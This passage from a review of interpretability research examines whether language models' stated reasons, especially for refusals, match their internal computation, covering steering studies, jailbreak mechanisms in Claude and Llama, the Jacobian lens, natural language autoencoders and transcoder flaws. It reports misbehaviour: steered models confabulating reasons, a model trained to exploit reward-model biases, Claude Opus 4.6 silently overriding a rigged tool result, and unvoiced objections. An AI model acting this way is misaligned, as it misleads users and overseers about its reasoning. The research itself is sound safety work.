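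Guo and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity on multiple-choice questions with hints. They copied activity from one prompt into another at many layers and positions, and measured how much each change affected the answer and the explanation. The correlation between the two effects was 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the behavioural constraint. Some correlation is expected because the answer and the explanation depend on the same question, so the difference between the two models is more informative than the 0.89 alone. That difference suggests that training can lead a model to base its explanation on the same activity as its answer. The researchers did not run this experiment on refusals, where the behavioural result was also weakest.

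### Steering the reason

If a stated reason depends on the internal state behind the refusal, changing that state should change the reason. Son and colleagues tested this on two types of refusal, those for safety and those for lack of knowledge, by adding the part of the model's internal activity specific to one type. Adding the knowledge part led to more discussion in the refusal of what the model could not know or verify, while adding the safety part led to more discussion of safety.

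This is the most direct evidence so far that the reason given in a refusal doesn't come only from reading the prompt, because the prompt stayed the same. But the researchers show it for only one matched pair of prompts and don't report how often it happens. The steering may also have changed the wording without changing the actual grounds for refusing. An intervention that only makes words such as "illegal" more likely would produce a safety rationale whatever had triggered the refusal.

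Explanations can also be misleading when steering changes decisions other than refusals. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), probes could detect a reasoning model's choice of action before its visible reasoning began. Steering could reverse that choice, and the models often produced made-up reasons for the new one. On a test of when to call a software tool, one type of steering reversed the decision more than 53% of the time in both models studied.

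In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), a small Qwen model normally said no when asked whether "telling on people" is appropriate. When the researchers steered it towards the opposite answer, it said yes and justified this by treating telling on people as the same thing as whistleblowing. The conclusion follows from the premise, but the premise is false, and the model wrote it only because of the steering. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) reports that an internal intervention made models misstate what the user had asked and then defend the mistake.

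In all three studies, the written reasoning depended on the model's internal state but gave a false account of the decision, which the steering had caused. The same could happen in a refusal if an irrelevant feature triggered it and the model constructed an ethical objection to fit. None of the studies tested this, and artificially strong steering may produce confabulation that is rare in normal use.

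### The missing experiment

Searches of preprints have found no study in which researchers ask a model why it refused or complied and then compare its reply with a traced circuit for that decision, though one may exist elsewhere. The closest work supplies parts of the method. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) examines responses to users who express suicidal thoughts and builds attribution graphs for selected tokens in the model's own response. Because the graphs all come from the same conversation, researchers can merge them into one graph for the whole response. This would help in studying a refusal whose reason comes several sentences after its first word.

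*Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) addresses the related question of what weakens a model's refusals. The researchers strengthen one internal concept at a time on 5,000 harmful requests and measure whether a general refusal score falls. They could check a model's own account against the resulting causal ranking, but the ranking describes tendencies over many requests, not the circuit behind one refusal.

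A direct experiment could begin with the bleach and ammonia request, because its graph is fairly clear and the single-chemical requests can serve as controls. After the refusal, researchers would ask the model many times, in different wordings, why it refused. They could sort the replies using Li and colleagues' categories of reasons for refusing. They would also record the specific danger named and, before anyone looks at the graph, write down what each reply implies about it.

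Researchers would then weaken the features that trigger the refusal according to the graph, in two separate runs. The first would test whether the model still refuses. In the second, the model would explain its original refusal, which would stay in the conversation so that the model could not infer from a changed response that the features had been weakened.

| Refusal | Stated reason | Most likely explanation |
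|---|---|---|
| Stops | Changes | Both depend on the same features |
| Stops | Stays the same | The model reconstructs the reason from the text |
| Continues | Changes | The features affect the wording but are not needed for the refusal |
| Continues | Stays the same | The graph has the wrong features, or backup features took over |

Even for the result in the first row, researchers would need a control in which they weaken unrelated features by the same amount. They would also need to trace how the model produces the word in its reply that names the danger. Without that trace, they would know that the features influence the explanation, but not how.

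The acronym jailbreak would be a harder test of self-explanation. It is easy to guess why a model refuses to advertise a toxic mixture, but few people would guess that Claude 3.5 Haiku recognised the jailbreak request only after restating it. Researchers could ask the model when it recognised the request and offer several accounts in random order, including the natural but apparently wrong one that it understood from the start and chose to help. They should also ask a different model the same question, giving it only the transcript. If that model picks the right account just as often, the original model's correct answers would not be evidence that it had any access to its own computation.

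## Checking a finding on other models and with other tools

Lindsey and colleagues traced the acronym jailbreak in one model with one method, so their account could be specific to that model or that method. Outside researchers can look for a similar mechanism in open models, and Anthropic can examine its newer models with tools that use different approximations.

A second model will not have the same features, so researchers have to decide beforehand what would count as the same result. For the acronym jailbreak, it could be that the model writes about a topic before it represents the request as harmful, or that supplying a missing feature produces a refusal. Finding only that features change during an attack would fit almost any explanation.

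### Paired graphs of harmless and attacked prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (July 2026) tried to make the comparison systematic. They built attribution graphs for 30 pairs of prompts to Llama-2-7B-chat, an open model from Meta. Each pair consisted of a harmless prompt and an attack meant to draw out harmful content. They matched features with similar activity across the two graphs, then measured how much the graphs differed overall, how many features had weakened and how many had appeared.

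Their fourth measure, path rerouting, starts from the 20 strongest paths in the harmless prompt's graph. If $A(p)$ is the product of the edge weights along path $p$, the score for that path is

$$R(p) = \frac{|A_{\text{attack}}(p) - A_{\text{harmless}}(p)|}{A_{\text{harmless}}(p)},$$

and the score for the pair is the average over the paths. A path that is equally strong in both graphs scores 0. A path that vanishes scores 1, but so does one that doubles in strength, so the measure records the size of a change and not its direction.

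Four of the 30 attacks succeeded. Only path rerouting was clearly related to success.

| Measure | Correlation with success | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Overall difference between graphs | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Weakened features | −0.13 | 0.50 |
| New features | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Path rerouting | 0.46 | 0.01 |

Wagle and colleagues conclude that successful jailbreaks route computation around safety features instead of switching them off, but four successes are too few to support so strong a conclusion. In the published scores, rerouting averaged about 1.18 in the successful attacks and 0.56 in the others. This result is sensitive to how a single response is classified. The response with the highest rerouting opens with "As a responsible and ethical AI language", which sounds like the start of a refusal. The researchers count it as a success because technical content follows. Counting it as a refusal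 would lower the correlation to about 0.32 and raise the p-value to about 0.09.

A more basic problem is that the baseline is a harmless prompt, which shouldn't activate refusal features, so an attack can't weaken them relative to it. The near-zero correlation for weakened features therefore doesn't mean that safety features stayed active during the jailbreaks. To find out whether they did, researchers would compare each attack with the same harmful request asked openly, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the question about a bomb.

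The graphs also connect features only at the same token position, so they leave out everything that attention moves from one position to another. Such graphs could not confirm or contradict the failure proposed in the acronym case, that attention did not connect "make" with "BOMB".

The finding did not hold up well in the researchers' own further tests. The main graphs cover only the first six of the model's 32 layers. When Wagle and colleagues extended them to 16 layers for the same 30 pairs, the correlation fell to 0.21 (p = 0.26). The old and new rerouting scores for the same pairs were essentially unrelated. The researchers blame poor transcoders in the middle layers and stand by the result for the first six. But the transcoders at layers 3 and 5 were also poor, accounting for only 21% and 44% of the variation in what they were supposed to reproduce.

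They also ran 500 pairs of prompts with unrelated subjects. The graphs in each pair had no paths in common, so the rerouting score was zero for every pair, including the 42 in which the attack succeeded. This result reflects a limit of the measure and isn't evidence against the idea, but it leaves the original correlation unreplicated.

The interventions also failed. For each of the four jailbreaks, the researchers set the three strongest new features to zero, but the model never went back to refusing. They suggest that an attack's effect is spread over many features, which is possible, since these three carried only about 15% of the new activity. They may also have changed the wrong features. Lindsey and colleagues restored a refusal by adding a missing feature rather than removing a new one. The study traces jailbreaks in only one model and none of its interventions worked, although its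 abstract mentions several models and interventions that improve robustness.

Path rerouting is at best a hypothesis to test on new pairs, using a better baseline and including attention. The study does not replicate the acronym finding or provide evidence against it.

### Signs of harm that persist during a jailbreak

In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) used a better-matched comparison, pairing harmful requests that a model refused with attacked versions of the same requests that it answered. Roughly 10,000 attack prompts yielded 378 pairs for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 176 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They measured how much each attention head contributed to the model's refusal direction at the end of the prompt, and did not build attribution graphs.

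In each model, about 20 heads, most of them in the earliest layers, contributed much less under attack than on the plain request. A similar number, mostly in the middle layers, contributed more. Overall activity along the refusal direction in the middle layers fell but did not disappear.

| Model | Activity on the plain request | Activity during a successful jailbreak | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
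| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.397 | 0.222 | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.0086 | 0.0062 | 72% |

Yin, Han and Li conclude that an attack can bypass a model's safety training without erasing its internal signs of harm. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) partly agrees, reporting that jailbreak prompts reduce the combined influence of the attention heads most important for safety in Llama-2. Different attacks weakened different heads, so jailbreaks need not share a single internal signature, even within one model.

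The percentages in the table are less decisive than they look. They average the absolute size of each head's activity, so a head that pushes away from refusal counts the same as one that pushes towards it. Under attack, some heads became strongly positive and others strongly negative. The comparison also has no figure for harmless requests, so it's hard to say how much of the remaining activity is related to harm.

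It is also unclear what the middle-layer heads respond to. The researchers separated each attacked prompt into the original request and the words the attacker added. On the request, the heads that attacks suppress and the heads that stay active behaved almost alike. The added words pushed the first group about 1.5 standard deviations down and the second about 1.5 up. Much of the activity that persists under attack may therefore be a response to the attack's wording. A model might have learned that such prompts are suspicious without representing what the user wants. Adding the same words to harmless requests would help test this, but the harmless prompts in this analysis were ordinary instructions.

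A detector built on the same idea gives some independent support. It classifies a prompt as harmful or harmless from the model's activity, without any training. On one set of attack prompts, the detector scored 0.98, compared with 0.27 when Gemma-2B's own refusals were used as the classifier, where 1 means every prompt was classified correctly. The model's activity therefore contained information that its behaviour did not reflect, although a detector could also rely on the style of an attack.

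Wagle and colleagues found something similar when they plotted Llama-2's activity. By layer 15, successful jailbreaks lay in the same region as openly harmful requests. Since the prompts concern similar subjects, the overlap could come from the topic alone.

### Whether a jailbroken model "knows"

A difference between the prompts explains much of the apparent contradiction between these findings and the acronym case, in which harmful-request features were barely active when Claude started to answer. The attacks on the Llama models left the harmful request readable in the prompt, while the acronym prompt hid the key word until Claude had written it. The measurements also aren't comparable, because one covers a few features in Claude and the other averages over many attention heads in Llama.

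A jailbroken model can therefore represent the harm from the start or only later, depending on the attack. In the acronym case, Claude usually kept complying even after it had restated the request and the relevant features were active.

The measurements don't establish that the model "knew" at that point, because information about harm can be present in a model's activity without any later computation using it to judge the request. The same uncertainty applies to the refusal probes on reasoning models, whose scores stay high while the model goes on to comply. Researchers need an intervention to show that the model uses the information. They have one in the acronym case, where strengthening a specific feature produced a refusal. That experiment shows that the model would have refused if it had represented the request more clearly, and doesn't suggest that it had understood the request and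 decided to help.

If the signs of harm persist in the prompt, a detector could stop a jailbreak before the model writes anything. With a prompt like the acronym, the detector would have to keep monitoring the model's activity during the response.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), an Anthropic study. At any layer and position, the lens lists the words from the model's vocabulary that the activity there makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. An attribution graph, by contrast, needs a trained transcoder, and people have to name its features.

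A simpler tool, the logit lens, applies the model's final conversion from vectors to words directly to an earlier layer. That assumes that every layer represents concepts in the same way, and in early layers the results are usually unreadable. The Jacobian lens first estimates how activity at a given layer translates into activity at the end:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

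The expression in brackets is a matrix, called a Jacobian. It records how a tiny change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would change the final vector at the same position or a later one. The researchers average this matrix over positions and over 1,000 prompts of ordinary text. To read an activation $h_\ell$, they multiply it by the average and apply the model's usual last steps:

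$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big),$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that turns a final vector into one score per word.

Averaging over many contexts separates a concept from its use in one sentence. For example, activity that represents France might lead a model to write "Paris" after a question about capitals and "euro" after one about currency. In the average, these effects partly cancel out, and the word most consistently associated with the activity is likely to be "France".

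Researchers can test such a reading by changing the representation behind it. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in a model's activity as it read a Spanish passage, the model said the passage was in French. But when asked to continue the text, it still wrote in Spanish. So the representation affected what the model reported about the language, but not its ability to use it.

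The researchers also tested the lens on a model whose hidden objective they already knew. Other researchers had trained it to exploit biases in the systems that score its responses. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens's output even on unrelated questions, but never for a version of the model without the hidden objective. Neither word appeared in the logit lens's output.

The lens can reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for and that a graph for a single output token might leave out. It doesn't show how the model arrived at that concept or which step followed. In its basic form, it also detects only concepts that match a single vocabulary entry. In the acronym case, it could detect "bomb" but not a request to make one, and the explanation of that jailbreak depends on distinguishing the two.

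#### Safety concerns while the model is still reading

In one example, a user says they took Tylenol and their pain is gone. Two versions of the message differ only in the dose, which is either standard or a dangerous overdose. Gurnee and colleagues read the model's activity at the word "is" in "all my pain is gone", before the user had asked for anything.

| Version of the model | Standard dose | Overdose |
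|---|---|---|
| Base model | pain, now, feels | pain, now, feels |
| After training as an assistant | safely, safe, maximum | unsafe, dangerous, WARNING |

Only the trained model's activity reflected the danger at this point, although both versions then gave similar responses. The researchers found the same pattern in a few small sets of prompts. In one set, users mentioned a bereavement in passing, and words such as "sorry" and "grief" became prominent earlier in the trained model than in the base model.

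This bears on the bleach and ammonia refusal, where the attribution graph for "I" could not show whether danger also shaped the later explanation. A model can evidently assess danger, in a form it could put into words, well before it responds. But it might still work out the danger again from the text when it writes a later warning. Researchers could check by removing the early assessment and seeing whether the warning disappears.

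#### An objection the model does not write

Gurnee and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no accepted right answer, such as better animal welfare or lower food prices. They then wrote the beginning of the model's response so that it picked the option it had not preferred. Immediately afterwards, "BUT" became prominent in the lens, much more so than in the base model. The effect was also much weaker when they had the model pick its preferred option, state a false fact or misreport someone else's preference.

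The model almost never voiced an objection. It argued for the option it had been given in 88% of cases and stopped in 11%. In the one remaining case, it said it had no preferences. But after a false fact or a misreported preference, it defended the error only 3% of the time.

A reader who saw only the argument would assume that it reflected the model's own choice. This is therefore one of the clearer examples of written reasoning that leaves out an internal conflict, though it involves no harmful request. The lens measures what a model is disposed to say, so "BUT" might mark disagreement, or it might mark a sentence that the model could have written but didn't. The comparison with the base model favours disagreement, but it doesn't show that the signal affected the argument that followed.

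### The workspace account and its critics

Gurnee and colleagues argue from results like these that the lens picks out a small set of representations that a model can report, keep active when asked and use in multi-step reasoning, while most of the model's processing takes place outside this set. They compare the set to the global workspace in neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. The comparison is about function, and they take no position on whether models have experiences.

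If they are right, a model should describe what is in the workspace well and the rest of its computation poorly. That might explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed how it added 36 and 59. Automatic arithmetic may happen outside the workspace, so the model described the textbook method instead.

Training results offer some support for a link between what a model reports and how it behaves. Researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks to ask about its principles, and trained it only on its answers. Its behaviour improved on tasks without interruptions. When they removed the concepts the training had added, most of the improvement disappeared.

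Anthropic invited responses from specialists and published them as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, call the finding a landmark. They connect it to the addition case and to experiments in which people invent reasons for their own choices, but they say the parallel has not been documented well enough in models. They also point to differences from the brain, where feedback loops keep information active. A transformer has no such loops within a single run.

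Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, find the case for a workspace inconclusive. Workspace theory describes a workspace that connects separate modules, and Gurnee and colleagues do not claim to have found such modules. Without them, it's less clear what it would mean to broadcast information to the whole system.

Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, sets aside the comparison with consciousness, but he is convinced that models store intermediate results in a shared space and that the lens gives partial access to it. He expects the lens to be useful for suggesting explanations of odd behaviour but less useful for confirming them, because it will miss some concepts and produce many false positives.

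Nanda's group also repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Experiments on typing errors and on questions in several languages replicated, but those on poetry and arithmetic did not. The group thinks its own mistakes or the weaker model could explain the failures. Questions with an intermediate step, such as finding the capital of the country that makes champagne, gave an ambiguous result. Swapping the intermediate country changed the answer, but swapping the answer directly worked better. Nanda suspects that the experiment could not separate the two steps because the questions Qwen could handle were too easy.

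He says the replication took few resources. The group used 25 prompts instead of 1,000, and a rough version for a model with 397 billion parameters took about an hour on eight data-centre chips. Other researchers can therefore check the lens on open models far more easily than they can train a new set of transcoders.

### Natural language autoencoders

A list of single words can be too sparse to interpret. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe internal activity in whole paragraphs (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

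The method uses two models, both derived from the one under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{AV}(h)}\big[\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2\big],$$

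where AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the reconstruction comes to the original. Performance is measured by the share of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A value of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The trained autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

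This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. The researchers first trained both models on summaries written by another model, and added a penalty that kept the verbaliser's text close to ordinary language. Paraphrasing a description or translating it into French barely affected the reconstruction, so they found little sign that the verbaliser was encoding information in a private code.

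Confabulation is the more serious problem. The verbaliser often produces false claims about the text the model has read, and the rate did not fall with training. For a passage on Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. This happens partly because the training objective can reward a false detail that helps the reconstructor. The wrong chronicle's name still indicates that the subject is Korean history.

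Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were true more often than specific claims, and that claims recurring at several nearby tokens were more reliable. They could establish this only for claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. It is unknown whether the same patterns hold for claims about what a model suspects or intends, which are the claims safety researchers care about most.

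Editing a description partly tests whether it captures something the model uses. In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while hidden instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the model's activations, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own. This produced more odd answers than a random change did. The edit did not name any number, so the description had apparently captured something the model used to choose.

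### A tool result that Claude did not report

The researchers used an autoencoder and an attribution graph together on a case from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to use a code tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491. The auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different result, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

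The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later went back to it. They also mentioned deception and something being incorrect, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model noticed the discrepancy when it answered, not that it had planned to deceive the user.

They then built an attribution graph for the answer. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model was reading the problem, and a feature for a number ending in 92 was active on the tool's output. Both contributed to the final answer, but the model gave the earlier result because it attended to that result more strongly. Unlike the graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, this one covers attention.

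The graph is good evidence for the claim about where 491 came from. It is much weaker evidence for the claim about deception, because features for the last digits of a number can't show why Claude didn't mention the conflict. Claude might have trusted its own sum and thought the tool was broken, in which case its answer would be reasonable, though its silence would still be misleading. The evidence for what Claude noticed, and when, is still text from an interpretability tool that often gets details wrong.

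A sum that Claude can't do without the tool would test this account. Claude would have no earlier answer, so it should report whatever the tool returns. Suppressing the "91" features should also make it report the tool's result on the original problem. As in the hinted cosine case, readers can't tell from the written answer where a number came from, but here the model reports its own result instead of the one it was given.

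### Errors that the tools share

Agreement between two tools is stronger evidence when their errors are more independent. Suppose each tool wrongly reports a concept 20% of the time. Both will be wrong 4% of the time if their errors are unrelated, but they could both be wrong as much as 20% of the time if their errors have the same cause.

Nanda points out that the Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders both rely on how a model represents words, but he still counts agreement between them as some corroboration. Pairing either tool with an attribution graph is more useful, because the graph traces connections between steps, while the other two tools only describe the model's state at one point.

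| Tool | What it adds | Weakness in common with attribution graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-head analysis | Measures the effect of attention | Covers only part of the computation |
| Jacobian lens | Finds concepts without a trained transcoder | Approximates a complicated model with simple linear effects |
| Natural language autoencoder | Describes combinations of ideas in sentences | Fails to reproduce part of the activity, and its labels can be wrong |

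Another weakness of the autoencoder is that its verbaliser is a language model, so it can produce plausible explanations for a refusal whether or not they are correct. If it detects that a prompt concerns bleach and ammonia, it might mention toxic gas because its training data associates those chemicals with it, regardless of why the model refused. Its description could then match the model's stated reason even if both were wrong about the cause.

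Evidence from outside the model's activity, such as its training data, avoids this problem. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model was giving too much weight to the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated response, and they later found such examples in the data.

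## How such a comparison goes wrong

A comparison between a model's stated reasoning and an attribution graph can go wrong in several ways. If the graph is missing a step the model used, a true explanation can look false. A loosely chosen label can also make the graph appear to support a false explanation.

### Published cases come from the successes

Lindsey and colleagues drew their case studies from the roughly one quarter of prompts that gave them satisfying insight. They call the cases existence proofs, meaning that each shows that a mechanism operates in one context but not how common it is. They also say that the limits of their tools have undoubtedly biased the sample.

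This bias would distort any estimate of how often models misdescribe themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives 100 explanations and half are false. If researchers get a readable graph for 40% of the false explanations and 10% of the true ones, they can read 25 graphs, and 20 of those contradict the explanation. They would estimate that 80% of the explanations are false, when 50% are. If the two percentages were reversed, they would estimate 20%. The real percentages of readable graphs are unknown.

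Reporting only the prompts that produce readable graphs doesn't invalidate a conclusion about one case, but it undermines claims about models in general. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint replication by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, compare a graph to an execution trace. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. Researchers can reduce the bias by choosing prompts in advance and reporting the unreadable graphs too.

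### A step can be missing from the graph but not from the model

Two scores measure how much a graph loses to error nodes. The completeness score is based on the inputs to each important node separately. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that passes through features all the way from the prompt to the output. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares transcoder designs on 100 prompts. Two cross-layer designs had completeness scores of 0.89 and 0.90 but replacement scores of only 0.58 and 0.62. *CLT-Forge* reports better figures for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, about 0.95 and 0.8.

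The two scores differ because small losses accumulate. If a tenth of every node's input comes from error nodes, the share of influence that a reader can follow back through five steps is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59.$$

A long chain of reasoning is therefore harder to recover than a short one, even when each link looks well explained.

Grouping features by hand leaves out more of the model's computation. Birardi and Paulo scored the published human annotation of the Dallas graph for Gemma-2-2B and found a completeness of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. Most of the influence on the answer lies outside the labelled groups, though the path through Texas can still be real.

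So a graph that shows no calculation doesn't prove that the model did none. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned rhyme words in only about half of the poems they studied. They say the model may not always plan, or their transcoder may lack features for some of the words. Likewise, Claude may have calculated the cosine it seemed to guess, even though the graph doesn't show it.

A replacement model can match the original model's outputs, even perfectly, and still compute them differently. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that the smallest of four models lacks a type of circuit that it calls extractive. To rule out a poor transcoder as the reason, it notes that the replacement model chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time. The transcoder could still have missed the circuit despite that agreement.

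A step missing from the circuit casts the most doubt on the verdict "contradicts". Researchers can support this verdict by showing that the transcoder has features for the missing step and that those features are active on a similar prompt.

### Inactive features can matter

A graph includes only active features, so it can leave out a feature that matters because it was switched off. For the question about Michael Jordan, the graph can show what promotes "basketball" without showing that the model would have declined to answer if such a feature had stayed on.

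A graph that leaves out inactive features could make a true explanation look false. Suppose a model answers a borderline medical question and says it did so because the user is a nurse. If the word "nurse" worked by suppressing refusal features, those features would be inactive, and the graph might have no path from "nurse" to the answer. A researcher who relied on the graph would conclude that the user's job made no difference.

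The usual remedy is to run a second prompt, such as the same question without the nurse, and look for features that are active in only one of the two. Lindsey and colleagues did this by comparing the acronym jailbreak with the open request. The method finds only the features that the second prompt activates, so a poorly chosen second prompt does not solve the problem.

### The right output by a different mechanism

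A transcoder learns to reproduce a model's activity, but it may use a different method than the model does. Researchers call this mechanistic unfaithfulness. The term applies to the replacement model, not to the original model's stated reasoning.

#### Skipped steps

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, makes the main independent criticism. A longer version on the forum LessWrong describes the experiments. The researchers built a tiny model by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. It takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The first layer computes

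$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),$$
$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second layer combines the results:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

If both pairs differ, $i$ is 1, and otherwise it is 0.

The researchers then trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly, so a graph from this transcoder would show one step where the model takes two. A per-layer transcoder recovered the real second step.

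The training penalty encourages such shortcuts because it depends on the combined size of everything a feature writes. If one feature writes with strength $d$ to each of $N$ layers, that size is $\sqrt{N}\,d$, whereas $N$ separate features, each writing to one layer, would have a total size of $Nd$. Over nine layers, that is $3d$ compared with $9d$. Once an early feature is active, letting it write to later layers adds little to the penalty.

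The evidence from real models is less direct. When the researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2, the cross-layer one often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer one had similar numbers across layers. In the cross-layer graphs for Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contributions to the answer came from the first two layers.

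They also traced how Gemma predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence. The per-layer graph includes general features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls, and suppressing them made the model write "selling". The cross-layer graph has no equivalent features and suggests that the model memorised the text. If Gemma had explained that the list needed another verb of the same form, the per-layer graph would have supported that explanation and the cross-layer graph would have counted against it.

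#### How strong the criticism is

The tiny model proves that a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step. It doesn't show how often this happens in a language model, where a lookup table may be impractically large. The researchers acknowledge that in the licence case, the cross-layer graph could be right and the per-layer graph could show structure that the model doesn't have.

Readers of the LessWrong version raised other objections. One said that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and asked for a test of that. The researchers replied that two methods of multiplication can agree on every input and still differ. Another reader thought the licence case showed only that one transcoder had missed one feature. The researchers answered that the training objective encourages such misses, and that they were working on more cases. They preferred to fix the problem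 by counting the size of each layer's output separately. A commenter who had tried this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread across layers.

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders get better replacement scores than per-layer transcoders in GPT-2, even when the two have a similar number of parameters. But a better score doesn't rule out that a cross-layer transcoder skips real steps in the computation. A path that skips a step passes through fewer nodes and so loses less influence to error nodes, which could raise the score.

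#### Memorised examples and broken patterns

Per-layer transcoders can also use the wrong mechanism. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a transcoder to imitate a model that takes the absolute value of each number in a list. On varied data, the transcoder learned almost exactly the right features. When one list made up 5% of the training data, it learned a feature for that whole list, although the model treated that list no differently from any other.

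Stock refusals repeat the same phrases many times, so a transcoder trained on them could conceivably learn a feature that the model doesn't have. Olah did not test language models, but he found that such a false feature disappeared when training also penalised differences in how the transcoder and the model respond to tiny changes in the input. He describes the work as very preliminary and doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models.

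Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues add that transcoders can "shatter" geometric patterns. Other research suggests that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, but attribution graphs show lookup features for particular combinations of digits. When the AI company Goodfire traced how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, it found features that each respond to a narrow range of years. One promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help the model choose a later year. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* concludes that the method finds interesting structure but may break a computation down differently than the model does.

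If Claude represents the numbers as a helix when it adds 36 and 59, the description of its method would change, but its account of carrying the one would still be wrong. A skipped step would be a more serious problem. Claude might compute a carry at one layer and use it at a later one, and the transcoder could have replaced both steps with a direct path. The untried swap to features for 1 and 4 would help show whether this happened, because it tests the original model's answer. For other cases, researchers can compare cross-layer and per-layer graphs, or break the link between two layers and see whether the answer changes.

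### Interventions stronger than anything natural

Researchers often have to push features far beyond their normal activity to change a model's answer. Lindsey and colleagues sometimes needed even larger changes when they replaced Texas with places that are not US states, and they suggest that the features for those places fit the circuit less naturally. Such a strong intervention may create a path that the model doesn't ordinarily use, so it can wrongly support a "matches" verdict.

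Controls of similar strength help show whether an effect depends on the chosen features or only on how strongly they were amplified. Birardi and Paulo amplified features by a default factor of 20 and searched for a better factor when that failed. This succeeded for 73% of pairs of states. The rate was 0.7% with random features and 4.2% with the features that had the most influence in the graph, whatever their labels, so strength alone doesn't explain the result.

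The 73% is still the success rate of a search, because the researchers tried seven combinations of city, state and capital features for each pair and counted the best. They searched the random sets the same way, so the comparison is fair, but a single intervention chosen in advance would have succeeded less often.

### Labels and expectations

A feature's label can be accurate but too broad. One of the features that Lindsey and colleagues grouped under "Texas" responds to law and government in Texas. The legal part didn't matter for naming the capital, but it could matter elsewhere. Similarly, a feature labelled "harmful request" might respond mainly to illegality. If the model said it refused because someone could get hurt, a researcher might use the label to conclude that this reason matched the computation. Testing the feature on illegal but harmless requests and on dangerous but legal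 ones would expose the error.

Expectations can also bias the comparison, because a researcher who already believes the model's explanation can search a large graph for features that fit it and ignore the rest. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained reader can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes. However, the paths a reader notices first may be the ones they expected.

The researchers settled on their labels before intervening, but they did not register their hypotheses in advance or compare results blind. Still, their results sometimes contradicted their expectations. For example, they expected Claude to improvise its rhymes but found that it planned them.

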